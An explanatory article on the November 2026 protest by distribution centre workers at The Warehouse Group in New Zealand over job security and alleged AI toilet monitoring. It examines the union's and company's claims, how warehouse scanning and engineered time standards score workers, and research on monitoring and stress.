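# The November 2026 protest over monitoring and automation at The Warehouse Group's distribution centres in New Zealand

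## The protest, the company and the union

On Thursday 12 November 2026, several hundred distribution centre workers at The Warehouse Group, New Zealand's largest general retailer, protested in Auckland and Christchurch. The centres receive the company's stock and send it to stores and online customers. The workers' union, Workers First Union, was negotiating an employment agreement with the company and wanted the agreement to protect members whose work new machinery might take over. The union also alleged that the company was using artificial intelligence (AI) to track how long people spend in the toilet, which the company denies.

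The toilet allegation drew foreign coverage, and within two days news outlets in Britain, Russia and China had run the story. The union itself said its members were taking action over job security.

### What happened on 12 November

Reports of the crowd's size differ slightly but are compatible. *The Warehouse denies union claims of toilet monitoring at depots* (Tilo, 2026) cited Radio New Zealand (RNZ), the public broadcaster, for a figure of "several hundred" workers across the two cities. The British newspaper The Independent reported more than 300, a figure repeated by Lenta.ru's *Боящиеся ходить в туалет из-за ИИ-слежки работники вышли на протест* (2026) in Russia and IT之家's *新西兰最大零售商The Warehouse爆发员工抗议* (2026) in China. None of the three cited articles splits the total between Auckland and Christchurch.

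It is harder to say whether this was a strike, in which employees together stop or reduce work to put pressure on their employer. A rally needs no stoppage, since people can hold one before a shift or in a lunch break. Tilo describes the workers as rallying and protesting, and the Russian and Chinese articles also mention only a protest. But Tilo also cites a Facebook statement from the union in which its organiser, Hayley Courtney, said that workers were taking strike action. Two days after the protest, Phillips (2026) reproduced an RNZ photograph from Auckland in *Picket Sign of the Week*, a feature of the American Labor Heritage Foundation, with a caption that places the staff "on the picket line". This also suggests a strike, since a picket is a group of workers who stand outside their workplace to win support, usually while they are on strike.

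The union's statement deserves the most weight because the union would have called any strike, so members most likely walked off the job and used the time to rally. When Workers First struck at two other retailers that spring, it announced in advance that the strikes would last two hours at one and four at the other. But the accounts of 12 November give neither a start nor a finish time, so it is impossible to judge how much stock the stoppage held up.

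One protester, who had worked at a distribution centre for 23 years, asked whether they looked like a robot and said they had come because people should be doing these jobs, according to IT之家's retelling of The Independent's report. Courtney told RNZ that some workers had been with the company for 15 to 30 years and would struggle to find other work with unemployment at an 11-year high.

Richard Parker, the company's chief people officer, rejected the toilet allegation and said the company would consult staff about changes to their work. Articles from 13 and 14 November report no settlement or second stoppage.

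### The company and the work

The Warehouse Group employs about 10,000 people and trades under three brands. The Warehouse sells clothing, toys, homeware and groceries from large stores, Warehouse Stationery sells office and school supplies, and Noel Leeming sells electronics and appliances. Stephen Tindall opened the first Warehouse store in Auckland in 1982, and the chain grew by selling imported goods at low prices. This trade depends heavily on distribution because much of the stock arrives by sea in bulk and has to be sent out in small mixed loads to individual stores and households.

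In a distribution centre, one group of workers unloads containers and checks the contents against the order. Drivers then use forklifts and similar machines to lift the pallets onto storage racks several levels high. When a store or an online customer orders something, a worker goes to the racks and collects it. This job, known as picking, involves a lot of walking in a conventional warehouse. Packers then box the goods, and loaders put them on trucks.

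Software directs most of this work. A warehouse management system tracks where every item is, assigns tasks and records what each worker has done. Workers use it through a scanning device, a handheld or worn barcode reader that shows the next task and records the time of each scan. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software assigns, measures or judges work, whether or not the software is AI. Parker told RNZ that the company monitors efficiency through this kind of scanning.

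Warehouses do stocktakes because the count in the system becomes wrong as goods break, go missing or end up in the wrong place. Parker said that at The Warehouse Group this used to mean people working at height in machinery every night. The company now uses drones that fly along the racks and photograph or scan the stock. It is also introducing what Parker calls goods-to-person automation, machinery that brings stock to a worker at a fixed station so that nobody has to walk the aisles. Courtney described a large robot at the Auckland centre that handles small items for new orders. Union members do both the counting and the picking, which is why the machines came up in the bargaining.

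### The union and its earlier strikes

Workers First Union organises workers in retail, transport, warehousing, manufacturing and banking. It was called FIRST Union until a few years ago, and some reports of the November protest, including Tilo's, still use the old name. The union was formed in 2011, when the National Distribution Union merged with Finsec, a union of finance workers.

A union's main business with an employer is the collective agreement, which the union negotiates and which binds the employer and the union members it covers. To replace an old agreement, one side opens bargaining by sending the other a written notice. Both must then act in good faith, which includes meeting, considering each other's proposals and responding to them. The union cannot sign the resulting draft until its members ratify it by a vote, under a procedure that the union must disclose when bargaining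 starts. If the members reject the draft, the negotiators resume bargaining, and the members may strike in the meantime. An agreement can last at most three years. If it expires while the parties are still bargaining over its replacement, its terms can stay in force for up to another year.

Union members at the department store chain Farmers rejected the company's offer, with more than 94% of those voting against it, according to Workers First Union's *Strike! Farmers department store workers will walk out tomorrow* (2026). A two-hour strike followed on 24 October. The union said the offer amounted to an average pay rise of 2.5% for most staff, less than the increase in the cost of living. News Wire's *Farmers staff strike again across New Zealand on Black Thursday* (2026) describes a second two-hour strike on 26 November, with pickets at stores in six cities.

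In the same weeks, about 300 workers at Ikea's Auckland store were preparing their first strike. News Wire's *Ikea workers strike in Auckland over weekend rates and pay* (2026) reported that 95% had voted for it, after the company offered what the union called a real-terms pay cut and refused the weekend rates it pays in Australia. The union was therefore involved in several disputes at the time of the protest at The Warehouse Group. Staff at Farmers and Ikea were fighting over pay, while Courtney's statement for the distribution centre workers was about keeping their jobs.

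The union had struck at the Auckland distribution centre at least twice before. The first of these strikes, in November 2020, lasted 24 hours. Inside Retail, a trade news site, reported that about 270 workers struck and that members had voted for the action the Friday before. According to Newshub (2020), the union blamed a breakdown in bargaining and the company's attempts to restructure.

It also objected to the company's use of labour-hire workers, whom an agency employs and supplies to the warehouse, so the warehouse can end their placement without dismissing anyone. Courtney, who was already the organiser then, accused the company of using them "en masse to avoid their responsibility as an employer". She said they had worked hard through the rush of online orders during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the company then dropped them without notice or reason.

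The restructuring had begun that winter. In June, RNZ's *Warehouse boss denies poor communication over job cuts* (2020) reported that the group was cutting about 1,000 jobs, with up to 130 going at head office and 950 full-time and part-time jobs going in stores. Six stores were to close, in addition to three closures already planned. In July, 1News' *Union lashes out at The Warehouse over citing Covid-19* (2020) reported a proposal to cut the equivalent of up to 320 full-time roles, affecting between 500 and 750 people once part-time, fixed-term and casual staff were included. The union suggested that the pandemic was an excuse.

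According to the company's figures, few of those cuts fell on the distribution centre. Its workers were busier than ever. Courtney told Inside Retail that they had watched hundreds of store staff lose their jobs while they rushed stock in and out of trucks. The company warned customers to expect stock shortages and late deliveries in the week of the strike. A one-day stoppage by 270 people was enough to disrupt a national chain, which partly explains why the union has been willing to strike there.

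A year later, on Tuesday 16 November 2021, some of the Auckland workers struck again. The union complained about wages, health and safety, and above all the slow pace of the talks. 1News' *Some Warehouse distribution centre workers striking today* (2021) reported that bargaining had gone on for six months and that the previous collective agreement, which covered about 300 workers, had expired in June. Workers were also worried about Covid-19 testing and how the company would carry out its plan to require all staff to be vaccinated. The union alleged that the company had told staff with weakened immune systems to return to work or go without pay.

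These reports came out before or during the strikes, so they cover the causes but not the outcomes. Since an agreement covering about 300 workers ran until June 2021, the November 2020 dispute either ended in a fairly short deal or concerned matters outside an agreement already in force. If the union's membership is still about that size, the more than 300 workers who protested across two cities in 2026 were a large part of it.

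### The 2026 bargaining round

By 12 November 2026, Courtney had said in the Facebook statement that Tilo cites that ratifying the new agreement without any protection of future employment would be like members "signing their own death warrant". Her wording implies that a text existed and that it lacked job security. It is unclear from her wording whether members had already voted on the text or what pay it offered them.

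The union wanted a contractual assurance that the company could not easily replace its members when it brought in new technology. Courtney stressed that they were "not trying to kill the robot or AI by any means". She regarded some job losses as inevitable and asked for ways to deal with them. The main one was redeployment, which means moving a worker whose job is ending to another job with the same employer. The alternative is redundancy, in which the employer dismisses a worker because it no longer needs the position.

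Parker replied that the company would always consult and would "look to retrain and redeploy people wherever we can in line with our obligations". He added that no employer can guarantee what roles will look like in the future.

The two sides sound close on redeployment, but they differ on the form of the promise. The company could change a statement to the press at its next restructure, and "wherever we can" lets it decide what is possible. A clause in a ratified collective agreement would hold for as long as the agreement runs, and the union could enforce it. Parker has a point about guarantees, since it would be strange for any retailer to sign a promise that nobody's role would ever change. But the mechanisms that Courtney described to RNZ would require less than that. New Zealand unions can also draw on *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025), a handbook for union organisers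 that includes model clauses for negotiating over AI in collective agreements.

Neither side has published its draft wording, so it is hard to tell how far apart the drafts were. The talks were still going on when the protest made the news. Courtney had by then been pursuing the toilet issue for eight months, but she declined to elaborate on it on RNZ's *Midday Report*, citing the discussions with the company.

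## What the union says and what the company answers

Nearly everything public about the dispute comes from Hayley Courtney, for the union, and Richard Parker, for the company. Both spoke during the bargaining, and each had an interest in how the dispute was reported. Courtney talked to RNZ and The Independent and posted a statement on the union's Facebook page. Parker replied in a statement to RNZ.

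### The union's case

Courtney emphasised different parts of her complaint about the toilets to different outlets. According to Tilo's account of the RNZ report, she called it "absolutely ludicrous" that supervisors and managers "follow people to the toilet" and tell them off for exercising a fundamental right. She told The Independent that the company was using AI to monitor how long workers spend in the toilet, according to IT之家 and Lenta.ru, which both retold the newspaper's article.

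Courtney also told The Independent that she believed some workers had then put off going to the toilet for as long as they could and had accidents. In IT之家's fuller account, she said excrement had turned up on the floor several times. She said nobody knew who it was or exactly what had happened, but she thought it must have been deeply embarrassing for the person. According to Courtney, matters improved after she took a firm stand.

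She had spent eight months on the issue, since about March 2026, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as something the union invented for the week of the protest. The core of the complaint also doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. Some workers will put off leaving the floor if they expect to be told off each time, whether a supervisor notices their absence on a computer or in person.

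Courtney said the drones had already shrunk the team that counts stock by hand. IT之家 reported that workers felt the company cared more about robots than about them. Courtney called their worries "genuine and real".

The union's demands are modest compared with its accusations. It accepts the machines and asks mainly for redeployment, or what Courtney called "meaningful work within the company". Long service matters here because much of what these members know is specific to the company's stock, sites and systems, and another employer would pay little for it.

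### The company's case

Parker said the company was "shocked and appalled" by the claim that staff were urinating and defecating on the floor at work, and added, "This has never happened." He also said the company does not track toilet use and had made this clear to staff.

He acknowledged that the company used scanning devices to monitor efficiency. He said distribution centres around the world had used the technology for decades and that it "is not AI as claimed" by the union.

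Parker was more specific about jobs. He said the drones had eliminated no roles and the goods-to-person automation had made no permanent position redundant. He added that the company had taken on three more temporary workers "in this area". He also credited the drones with making the stock count more accurate and ending the nightly work at height. The last point is a strong one for the company, since the union is unlikely to want its members to return to that work just to preserve it. Along with the pledge to retrain and redeploy staff, Parker praised them for doing an "excellent job" of learning new skills.

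### How far the answers meet the claims

Parker's statement does not address the allegation that supervisors follow people to the toilet, at least in the parts that Tilo, IT之家 and Lenta.ru quote or paraphrase. He responds about software, tracking and the state of the floor. Supervisors can follow workers without any software, so Parker could be right about every device even if Courtney's allegation is true. Workers are also best placed to confirm this allegation, because someone whose manager has followed them to the toilet door will usually know it, whereas few pickers can see what the warehouse management system does with their scans.

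The company has so far made the stronger case on whether the monitoring is AI. Parker named the kind of device and its purpose, and Courtney has not described any AI system that times toilet visits. But Parker's denial covers the scanning devices and not the drones, which retellings of The Independent's article describe as equipped with AI. The denial also does little to answer the underlying grievance. A list of scan times is enough to show that a worker did nothing on the system for twelve minutes, and a reprimand based on that list would feel the same to the worker whether or not an AI model had compiled the list.

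Parker's assurance that the company does not track toilet use could mean only that it keeps no record of toilet visits. That would be true of most warehouses, and a team leader could still see a gap between two scans and ask the worker to explain it. The assurance could also mean that nobody ever questions such a gap when the worker was in the toilet. Only this broader promise would address Courtney's complaint, and Parker did not clearly make it. His remark that the scanning "has nothing to do with bathroom use" is also ambiguous, since it could describe why the company bought the system or how managers use it. The next section covers whether scan records can reveal a toilet visit.

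He said the company had made its position clear to staff. Employers do not usually reassure people about toilet tracking unless somebody has asked. If the reassurance came before the protest, people in the company were already worried, which fits Courtney's account of having raised the issue for months.

The two sides contradict each other most directly over whether workers have relieved themselves on the warehouse floor, and reports of the union's claim differ. IT之家 and Lenta.ru report Courtney as saying that some people held on too long and had accidents. Tilo's opening sentence attributes a stronger claim to the union, that monitoring has "forced" workers to relieve themselves in the aisles. An accident is involuntary and may happen to someone on the way to the toilet, whereas the stronger claim suggests that people have given up on reaching the toilet and use the aisles instead, which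 would mean a far worse workplace. A reader can believe Courtney about the accidents and still reject the stronger claim.

Parker's denial covers both, because he said that nobody had urinated or defecated on the floor at all. If he meant this literally, he and Courtney cannot both be right. As a head office executive, he could know that no manager had reported an incident, but he could hardly know that none had taken place across sites that run at night. Courtney's evidence from the floor does not establish the cause either, because a sudden illness would leave the same evidence as fear of a supervisor, and if nobody knows who was responsible, nobody has been able to ask that person why it happened. She may have other reasons for blaming the monitoring, such as what members told her about delaying toilet breaks.

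The two sides' statements about jobs may be compatible, though they again appear to conflict. A stocktaking team can shrink without anyone losing a job if the company moves people to other tasks or does not replace those who leave. A later section examines both sides' claims. The statements also concern different periods. Parker's figures cover what has happened so far, while Courtney wants protection against what she called "the inevitable loss of jobs", which a record of no redundancies to date does not provide. Parker's refusal to guarantee future roles is close to the union's own reason for wanting a clause.

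It is unclear which machines the three temporary jobs relate to. Tilo's article gives the figure straight after mentioning the goods-to-person automation, while IT之家 links it to the drones. Either way, temporary jobs do little to reassure permanent staff worried about job security.

### The evidence each side has offered

Neither side has published any documents. The union has not released a warning letter, a screenshot of a monitoring report or a log of the incidents that Courtney described. The company has not released its monitoring policy or its notice reassuring staff, and it has not named the system it uses. Parker's figure of three temporary roles is the only staffing number either side has given. None of the articles mentions a complaint to a regulator.

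The union has gathered evidence on a large scale before. Three months before the protest, Workers First Union's *Thousands of retail workers say understaffing is driving abuse, injury and quitting* (2026) presented a survey of 2,403 retail workers. In stores that were always understaffed, 70% of respondents had experienced a safety incident, compared with 30% in well-staffed stores. The union also put forward a worker, Steve Day of Nelson, who had been attacked by a stranger while stocking supermarket shelves. A survey by a campaigning union needs careful reading, but outsiders can examine its figures and question Day. The union has offered no comparable evidence about toilets at the distribution centres. This may be because of the bargaining, which Courtney gave as her reason for not elaborating on air, or because the evidence is thin, and outsiders cannot tell which.

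None of these reports quotes a worker, named or anonymous, about the alleged toilet monitoring. The one protester IT之家 quotes, an unnamed worker with 23 years at a distribution centre, spoke about robots taking jobs. Everything about supervisors, timing and accidents comes through Courtney. She has represented these workers since at least 2020 and must hear a good deal from them, but she also negotiates on their behalf.

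Workers may have reasons to keep quiet. After staff at one of the company's stores complained of bullying, RNZ (2018) reported on an email in which The Warehouse told employees that it had investigated and that the claims were "not substantiated". The email also said the company would look into the conduct of those who had spoken to the media. Kate Davis, then the union's national coordinator for The Warehouse, feared that this was a "veiled threat". She also disputed the company's claim that it had responded swiftly, saying that staff had complained for years and that managers acted only after the union collected the complaints. The episode is eight years old and concerned a shop, so it is weak evidence about the distribution centres in 2026, though long-serving employees might well remember it when a reporter calls.

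In a dispute at the supermarket chain Woolworths, distribution centre workers who contacted the NZ Herald and asked to remain anonymous disagreed about the headsets they wore. One said that the time targets they received through the headsets were stressful and often unattainable, and that "every move is analysed". Another liked the headsets and enjoyed trying to beat a personal best, but accepted that others struggled. Woolworths replied that "performance is not shared or compared", which left open whether the targets were too tight. The union confirmed that the company had also asked it to stop members from speaking to the media. Union members at The Warehouse Group may be just as divided about their scanning devices, and a single spokesperson is unlikely to convey that.

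### How the allegation became a headline

The most lurid version of the story originated in New Zealand. RNZ's report, which Tilo links to, has the words "defecating in aisles" in its web address, as part of a claim that the company denies. This may also explain how Parker answered, because a company facing such a claim will deny it first and can easily leave the less startling claim about supervisors unanswered.

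Tilo, who writes for a human resources magazine, put the company's denial in the headline and called the monitoring a union claim. As the story spread, reports qualified the claim less. Lenta.ru's headline says that workers afraid to go to the toilet because of AI surveillance had come out to protest, without marking the surveillance as an allegation. In the article's first sentence, the Russian word for "allegedly" applies only to the use of the aisles, and the surveillance is again stated as fact. Parker's denial appears further down.

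IT之家 did much the same. Its headline states that the company uses AI to manage even toilet time, though the article opens by calling this an accusation. It attributes the accusation to employees but quotes only Courtney in support, so a reader could easily think that several workers had made the accusation.

By 14 November, a writer named Kumar had published a Telugu-language comment piece in India on the website Gulte, under a headline to the effect that even the washroom offers no escape from AI. Kumar names neither Courtney nor Parker and gives the company's denial one sentence. But his description of the workers' main objection is more cautious than the headlines elsewhere. He writes that they fear the system counts a trip to the washroom as time away from work. A system could do that without using AI or recording where the worker went.

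## What the scanning devices record, and whether they can show time spent in the toilet

A toilet visit appears in scan records as several minutes in which the worker completed nothing. Whether a supervisor notices those minutes depends on how the software turns scans into a score and which gaps it flags.

### From a scan to a score

At Amazon's French warehouses, workers use their scanning devices to identify themselves and receive instructions, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024). Everything a device records after a worker logs on is therefore linked to that worker.

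The warehouse management system then assigns a task, such as collecting 96 items from various places on the racks. The picker walks to the first place, scans a barcode, takes the item and moves to the next. The scan confirms that the right item has left the right shelf, which keeps the stock count correct. A retailer would want this record even if it did not care how fast anyone worked.

But the times of the scans also show how long the worker took between items. Amazon's French subsidiary stored the data from every scan and used it to measure each worker's quality of work, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024) by CNIL, France's data protection authority.

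To judge whether a worker is fast or slow, many warehouses use an engineered standard, a calculated time in which management expects a trained worker to finish a given task. Completing a task earns the worker its standard minutes, however long it really took. The worker's performance rate is then:

performance rate = standard minutes earned ÷ minutes worked

Someone who completes tasks worth 400 standard minutes in 400 minutes scores 100%, and someone who needs 500 minutes for them scores 80%.

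Gap time is time in a shift when the system records no task activity by a worker. In InDaily's *Why Woolworths warehouse workers can't sleep at night* (2024), Lauren Kate Kelly, a doctoral researcher who has also worked with an Australian warehouse union, lists everyday hold-ups, including congested aisles, spilled pallets and flat batteries. A toilet visit leaves the same blank in the record. The employer can excuse the gap or count it as time worked, which lowers the worker's rate. It could also have workers enter a reason for each gap. If "toilet" were one of the listed reasons, the company would be keeping a record of toilet visits, and Parker's denial would be false.

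Supervisors typically see a list of workers with a rate beside each name, sometimes with a warning when somebody has scanned nothing for a while. The CNIL found that managers at Amazon in France could use the live figures to see who needed help or who could move to a busier task. The company also used the stored figures to assess employees every week.

### How engineers set the standard

According to the trade magazine DC Velocity, industrial engineers usually develop the standards from on-site observation, software calculations and benchmarks, then check them in practice. Picking is among the tasks that most often have a standard. *Engineered labor standards*, a guide from the software supplier Infios, explains that the engineer breaks the task into small movements such as reaching and grasping, times each one repeatedly and then adds allowances.

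The allowances are necessary because nobody can pick without a pause for a whole shift. *Maynard's Industrial Engineering Handbook, Fifth Edition* includes time for personal needs, fatigue and delay in its definition of a time standard. The National University of Singapore (2019) used this formula in a time study of two warehouses:

standard time = observed time × performance rating × (1 + allowance)

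The performance rating corrects for the pace of the worker the engineer timed. The study set the allowance at 15%. If an engineer times a pick at 11.1 minutes and judges that the worker was going 10% faster than normal, the standard is 11.1 × 1.1 × 1.15, or about 14 minutes, of which 12.2 are for the work and 1.8 are allowance.

The rating is a judgement, and workers have reason to be wary of it. If the engineer in the example had mistaken the quick worker's pace for a normal one, the standard would have been 12.8 minutes. In Labor Notes' *Warehousing Gets Lean and Mean*, Carlos Rubio, who filled orders at a Californian distribution centre of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, said management should time several people and discard the extremes, but instead kept timing the fastest people, the tall ones and those who wanted to show off. He also complained that management refused to adjust the standards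 for the sizes and weights of seasonal goods, which could matter at a general retailer too.

Employers usually set the share for personal needs by company policy or negotiate it with a union. *Personal, Unavoidable Delay, and Fatigue Allowances for Setting Performance Standards* (Das, 1990) argued that it should be a fixed number of minutes per shift, because personal needs do not depend on how fast someone works. Under a percentage, a picker who does a fifth more work also gets a fifth more toilet time, and a slow picker gets less. A fixed allowance would give both the same time, though Das recommended it partly because it would save companies a good deal in labour costs.

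### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative and does not describe The Warehouse Group. RNZ's *Can workers say no to controversial headsets?* (2024) cites a Guardian article in which a Woolworths worker in Australia complained that she was told through her headset that picking 96 items from several locations should take 14 minutes. That is 8.75 seconds per item, including walking.

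Suppose a picker works exactly to this standard but spends six minutes going to the toilet halfway through the task. The task takes 20 minutes and earns 14, so the picker scores 14/20, or 70%. A picker who makes two such visits in a shift of 450 working minutes, and is otherwise exactly on standard, earns 438 minutes and scores 438/450, or 97.3%. If the employer excuses the gaps, they don't count as minutes worked, and both scores return to 100%.

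| Period measured | Standard minutes earned | Minutes including gaps | Score with gaps counted | Score with gaps excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 96-item pick, one visit | 14 | 20 | 70% | 100% |
| One hour, one visit | 54 | 60 | 90% | 100% |
| 450-minute shift, two visits | 438 | 450 | 97.3% | 100% |

A 12-minute toilet visit looks like a serious lapse in a report on single tasks but barely shows in a report on the whole shift. To finish the shift at 100%, the picker would have to either make up about 82 items by working nearly 3% faster for the other 438 minutes or not go to the toilet.

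An employer could object that the standard already includes time for the toilet, so excusing the gap would give the worker this time twice. This is a fair point over a whole shift. With an allowance of 15%, a 450-minute shift includes about 59 minutes for personal needs, fatigue and delay combined. A picker who works at the normal pace and loses no more than 59 minutes, including toilet visits, will score at least 100%. The picker in the example falls short because tiredness and hold-ups have already used up the allowance.

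The objection is weaker for a single task. Each 96-item pick includes only 1.8 minutes of allowance, so a six-minute toilet visit uses up the allowance for more than three picks. The task will look slow even under a generous standard. A supervisor who questions it may be asking the worker to justify time the company has already granted.

Workers at Amazon's British sites face a similar problem. For the *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 of them about how the company manages their work. Those who handle stock have a target rate, which they understood to mean items per hour. "If you disappear for 2 or 3 minutes, your rate goes down," a picker said.

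The workers also understood that those in the bottom 5% could face questions from managers, coaching or a negative entry on their record. Someone is always in the bottom 5% of such a ranking, however hard everyone works. A score of 97.3% could put a worker there on one shift but not the next, depending on what colleagues scored.

### How long a gap must last before anyone asks

The employer decides which gaps in scanning come to a supervisor's attention. Amazon's French warehouses are the best-documented example because a regulator and a court both examined how the company measured inactivity there.

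The CNIL investigated after press reports about the warehouses and also received complaints from employees. In December 2023 it fined Amazon's French subsidiary €32 million, partly over three measures the company derived from scans. "Idle time" flagged periods of ten minutes or more without a scan, and "latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes. The "stow machine gun" flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that rushing leads to mistakes.

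The regulator accepted that Amazon had good reason to use scanning devices to run its warehouses. But it thought that measuring interruptions so precisely could force employees to justify every pause. It also objected to the company keeping all the data and the resulting figures for 31 days, when live data and weekly summaries would have been enough.

Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The court ruled on 23 December 2025 that all three measures were lawful, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest by an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts. It found that they did not exceed what the company's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or working conditions. But the court agreed with the regulator about the 31 days, and reduced the fine to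 €15 million.

It is unclear whether these measures would have caught a six-minute toilet visit, because descriptions of the latency measure differ. Under the CNIL's description, any interruption of that length would have registered. But PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, reports in its account of the court's ruling that the measure covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. If so, a six-minute visit in the middle of a work period would have triggered neither the latency flag nor the idle-time flag, though the scan times would still have shown the gap. A twelve-minute visit would have counted as idle time under either description.

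Amazon said the idle-time measure was meant to catch supply chain problems quickly, not to control workers' every movement. In an AFP report published by SecurityWeek, the company also said it would raise the threshold from 10 minutes to 30. Very few toilet visits last that long. A company can make this change in software without replacing its scanners, and The Warehouse Group could do the same if its system issues similar warnings.

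The French decisions show that warehouses can use ordinary scanning devices to record each worker's inactivity, which is the technical part of the union's complaint. They do not bind a New Zealand employer, and they are not evidence that The Warehouse Group records inactivity this way or that its supervisors use such records to question workers about time in the toilet.

### Time targets in New Zealand headsets

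Other distribution centres in New Zealand do time individual tasks. Foodstuffs, one of the country's two main supermarket groups, told RNZ in November 2024 that it had used headsets to direct its workers for 20 years. The headset announces a recommended time when a task starts and the time taken when it ends. If the picker in the worked example wore one, it would announce 20 minutes for a 14-minute job. Foodstuffs said it based the recommended times on what a trained worker could safely achieve.

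Its rival Woolworths at first told the NZ Herald that its workers in New Zealand used headsets only to receive jobs and that "no timeframe per job is provided over the headset". The company later withdrew this, blaming a misunderstanding, and confirmed that these workers did receive time limits.

The correction shows that a large employer can be wrong in public about what its own devices do, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Parker's statement for The Warehouse Group is also a brief reply to the press, and it would be more convincing if the company described what its supervisors see on the screen.

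Woolworths also told RNZ that it set its New Zealand standards with local unions and used the standards to plan staffing and identify training needs. If so, unions in New Zealand already have some say over how long a task should take, and could use it to negotiate over toilet time. Having a say does not guarantee a comfortable pace, since some Woolworths workers found the targets unattainable.

### Whether the monitoring is AI

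The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Many governments have adopted or adapted this definition, in which inference is the crucial requirement. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same definition, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

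By this test, the calculation in the worked example is not AI. The software subtracts one time from another, divides an engineer's standard by the result, and perhaps compares a gap with a manager's chosen limit. Parker is also right that such methods are old. In her InDaily article, Kelly traces engineered standards to the stopwatch studies of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer of the early 20th century. *Physical Fatigue and Stresses in Warehouse Operations* (1983), from NIOSH, the American government's institute for workplace health research, examined the physical strain on grocery pickers working at a "100 percent performance level".

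A system that learns from data might instead use thousands of earlier picks to estimate how long a pick should take, or predict which workers were likely to miss their targets, without an engineer writing the rule. Some systems fall in between. Amazon told the chair of a British parliamentary committee that it based its site targets partly on average rates over the previous four weeks, according to Ustek Spilda and colleagues. These targets change with the data, but calculating an average takes only a fixed formula.

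The same company has used machine learning to forecast demand since 2009. A warehouse can therefore use AI to decide how much stock to order, and simple arithmetic to measure the workers who handle it. Ustek Spilda and colleagues argue for judging such technology by its overall effect on workers, because looking at each component separately can miss the pressure the components create together. This is probably the best defence of the union's use of the term "AI". But it would require evidence that AI influences the pace of work or the monitoring at The Warehouse Group, and the union has not published any.

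Journalists have used the label "AI" loosely before. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the French regulator, the CNIL, had found "artificial intelligence systems" measuring idle time at Amazon. The CNIL did not use that term in its own account, and flagging ten minutes without a scan does not require AI.

Whether a system is called AI matters less to a worker than how supervisors use its records, although AI could make a score harder to challenge. Even the employer might be unable to explain how an AI system reached a score, whereas anyone with the scan times and the standard can check a performance rate by hand. But workers often lack those figures, which makes a simple rate hard to challenge too. Kelly wrote in InDaily that pickers at Woolworths in Australia did not know what they had to do to comply fully with their pick rate.

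### What is known of The Warehouse Group's system

The company has said more about its software to trade journalists and shareholders than it has during the dispute. In an interview for Supply Chain Digital's *The Warehouse Group*, Chris Foord, then the company's logistics chief, said it was introducing a warehouse management system from the software supplier Manhattan Associates. The interview also ran in SupplyChain Magazine (2019). Foord expected the system to save more than NZ$5 million a year. He said it would give the company a better view of its departments and tasks, and use real-time information to assign work by the most productive and efficient route.

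The Warehouse Group's *Our Network* (2019), from its annual report, reports a new warehouse management system for online orders. The company's *Our Expertise* reports one integrated system across all its distribution and online fulfilment centres. In another annual report, the company said it had replaced the old software at its South Island distribution centre to raise productivity and keep stores better stocked. These sources suggest that the company has long had the basic equipment for measuring work by scans.

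Which system the company uses now is less certain. iStart's *ERP rollout ‘progressing well’ for Warehouse Group* describes the launch of another warehouse management system, apparently around 2023, but doesn't name the supplier. This could be a later stage of the Manhattan project or a different product.

Even if Manhattan is still the supplier, that doesn't show whether The Warehouse Group uses AI. In 2026 Manhattan was promoting the "expanding use of AI-driven capabilities" in its warehouse software, according to AAP's *Manhattan Associates Announced ABA100® Winner for Supply Chain Innovation*, a press release. Customers receive new functions through regular updates, so a warehouse could gain AI features without changing its workers' scanning devices. There is no public evidence that The Warehouse Group uses these features. The only machine learning that Supply Chain Digital mentions at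 the company was for cleaning up its master data.

In these accounts the company does not mention engineered standards, individual performance rates or gap reports. Parker's statement that the company uses scanning devices to monitor efficiency implies that it measures output somehow, but the measure could be anything from a nightly total for each site to a live score for each picker. A copy of the report that supervisors use, with names removed, would show whether it lists individual gaps. Finding out how supervisors respond to any gaps would also require the company's instructions to them and workers' accounts of the conversations that followed.

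## What research finds about close monitoring and workers' health

Workers whose employers monitor them electronically report slightly more stress than other workers, and there is little sign that monitoring makes them more productive. Surveys of warehouse workers also link pressure to work fast with injuries and difficulty getting to the toilet, but those surveys are less reliable. None of this research covers The Warehouse Group, so it can help readers judge whether the union's complaint is plausible but cannot show whether it is true.

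### Stress, job satisfaction and output

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link, monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. Both correlations are small, and the first means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress between people.

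The average may understate the effect in real jobs. The correlation between monitoring and stress was zero in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplaces. The difference is unsurprising, since one laboratory experiment had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But the workplace research was mostly done in call centres, and only one of the pooled studies came from New Zealand.

Employers monitor people largely to get more work out of them, but Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, with a margin of error that allows for only a very small average gain. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to slack off or break workplace rules. This could be because people resent the monitoring and retaliate, or because employers monitor more closely where they already have trouble.

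*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of another large analysis, found a higher correlation with stress, 0.19. It also found a small gain in how well people did their tasks, but the larger version the team later published did not confirm this.

### Being measured and being disciplined

Courtney complains mainly about supervisors telling workers off, which a company could stop without removing any scanners. To separate the effect of scanning from the effect of reprimands, researchers would need to compare warehouses that record the same scans but differ in whether supervisors question workers about gaps. Neither meta-analysis includes such a comparison, though both offer clues.

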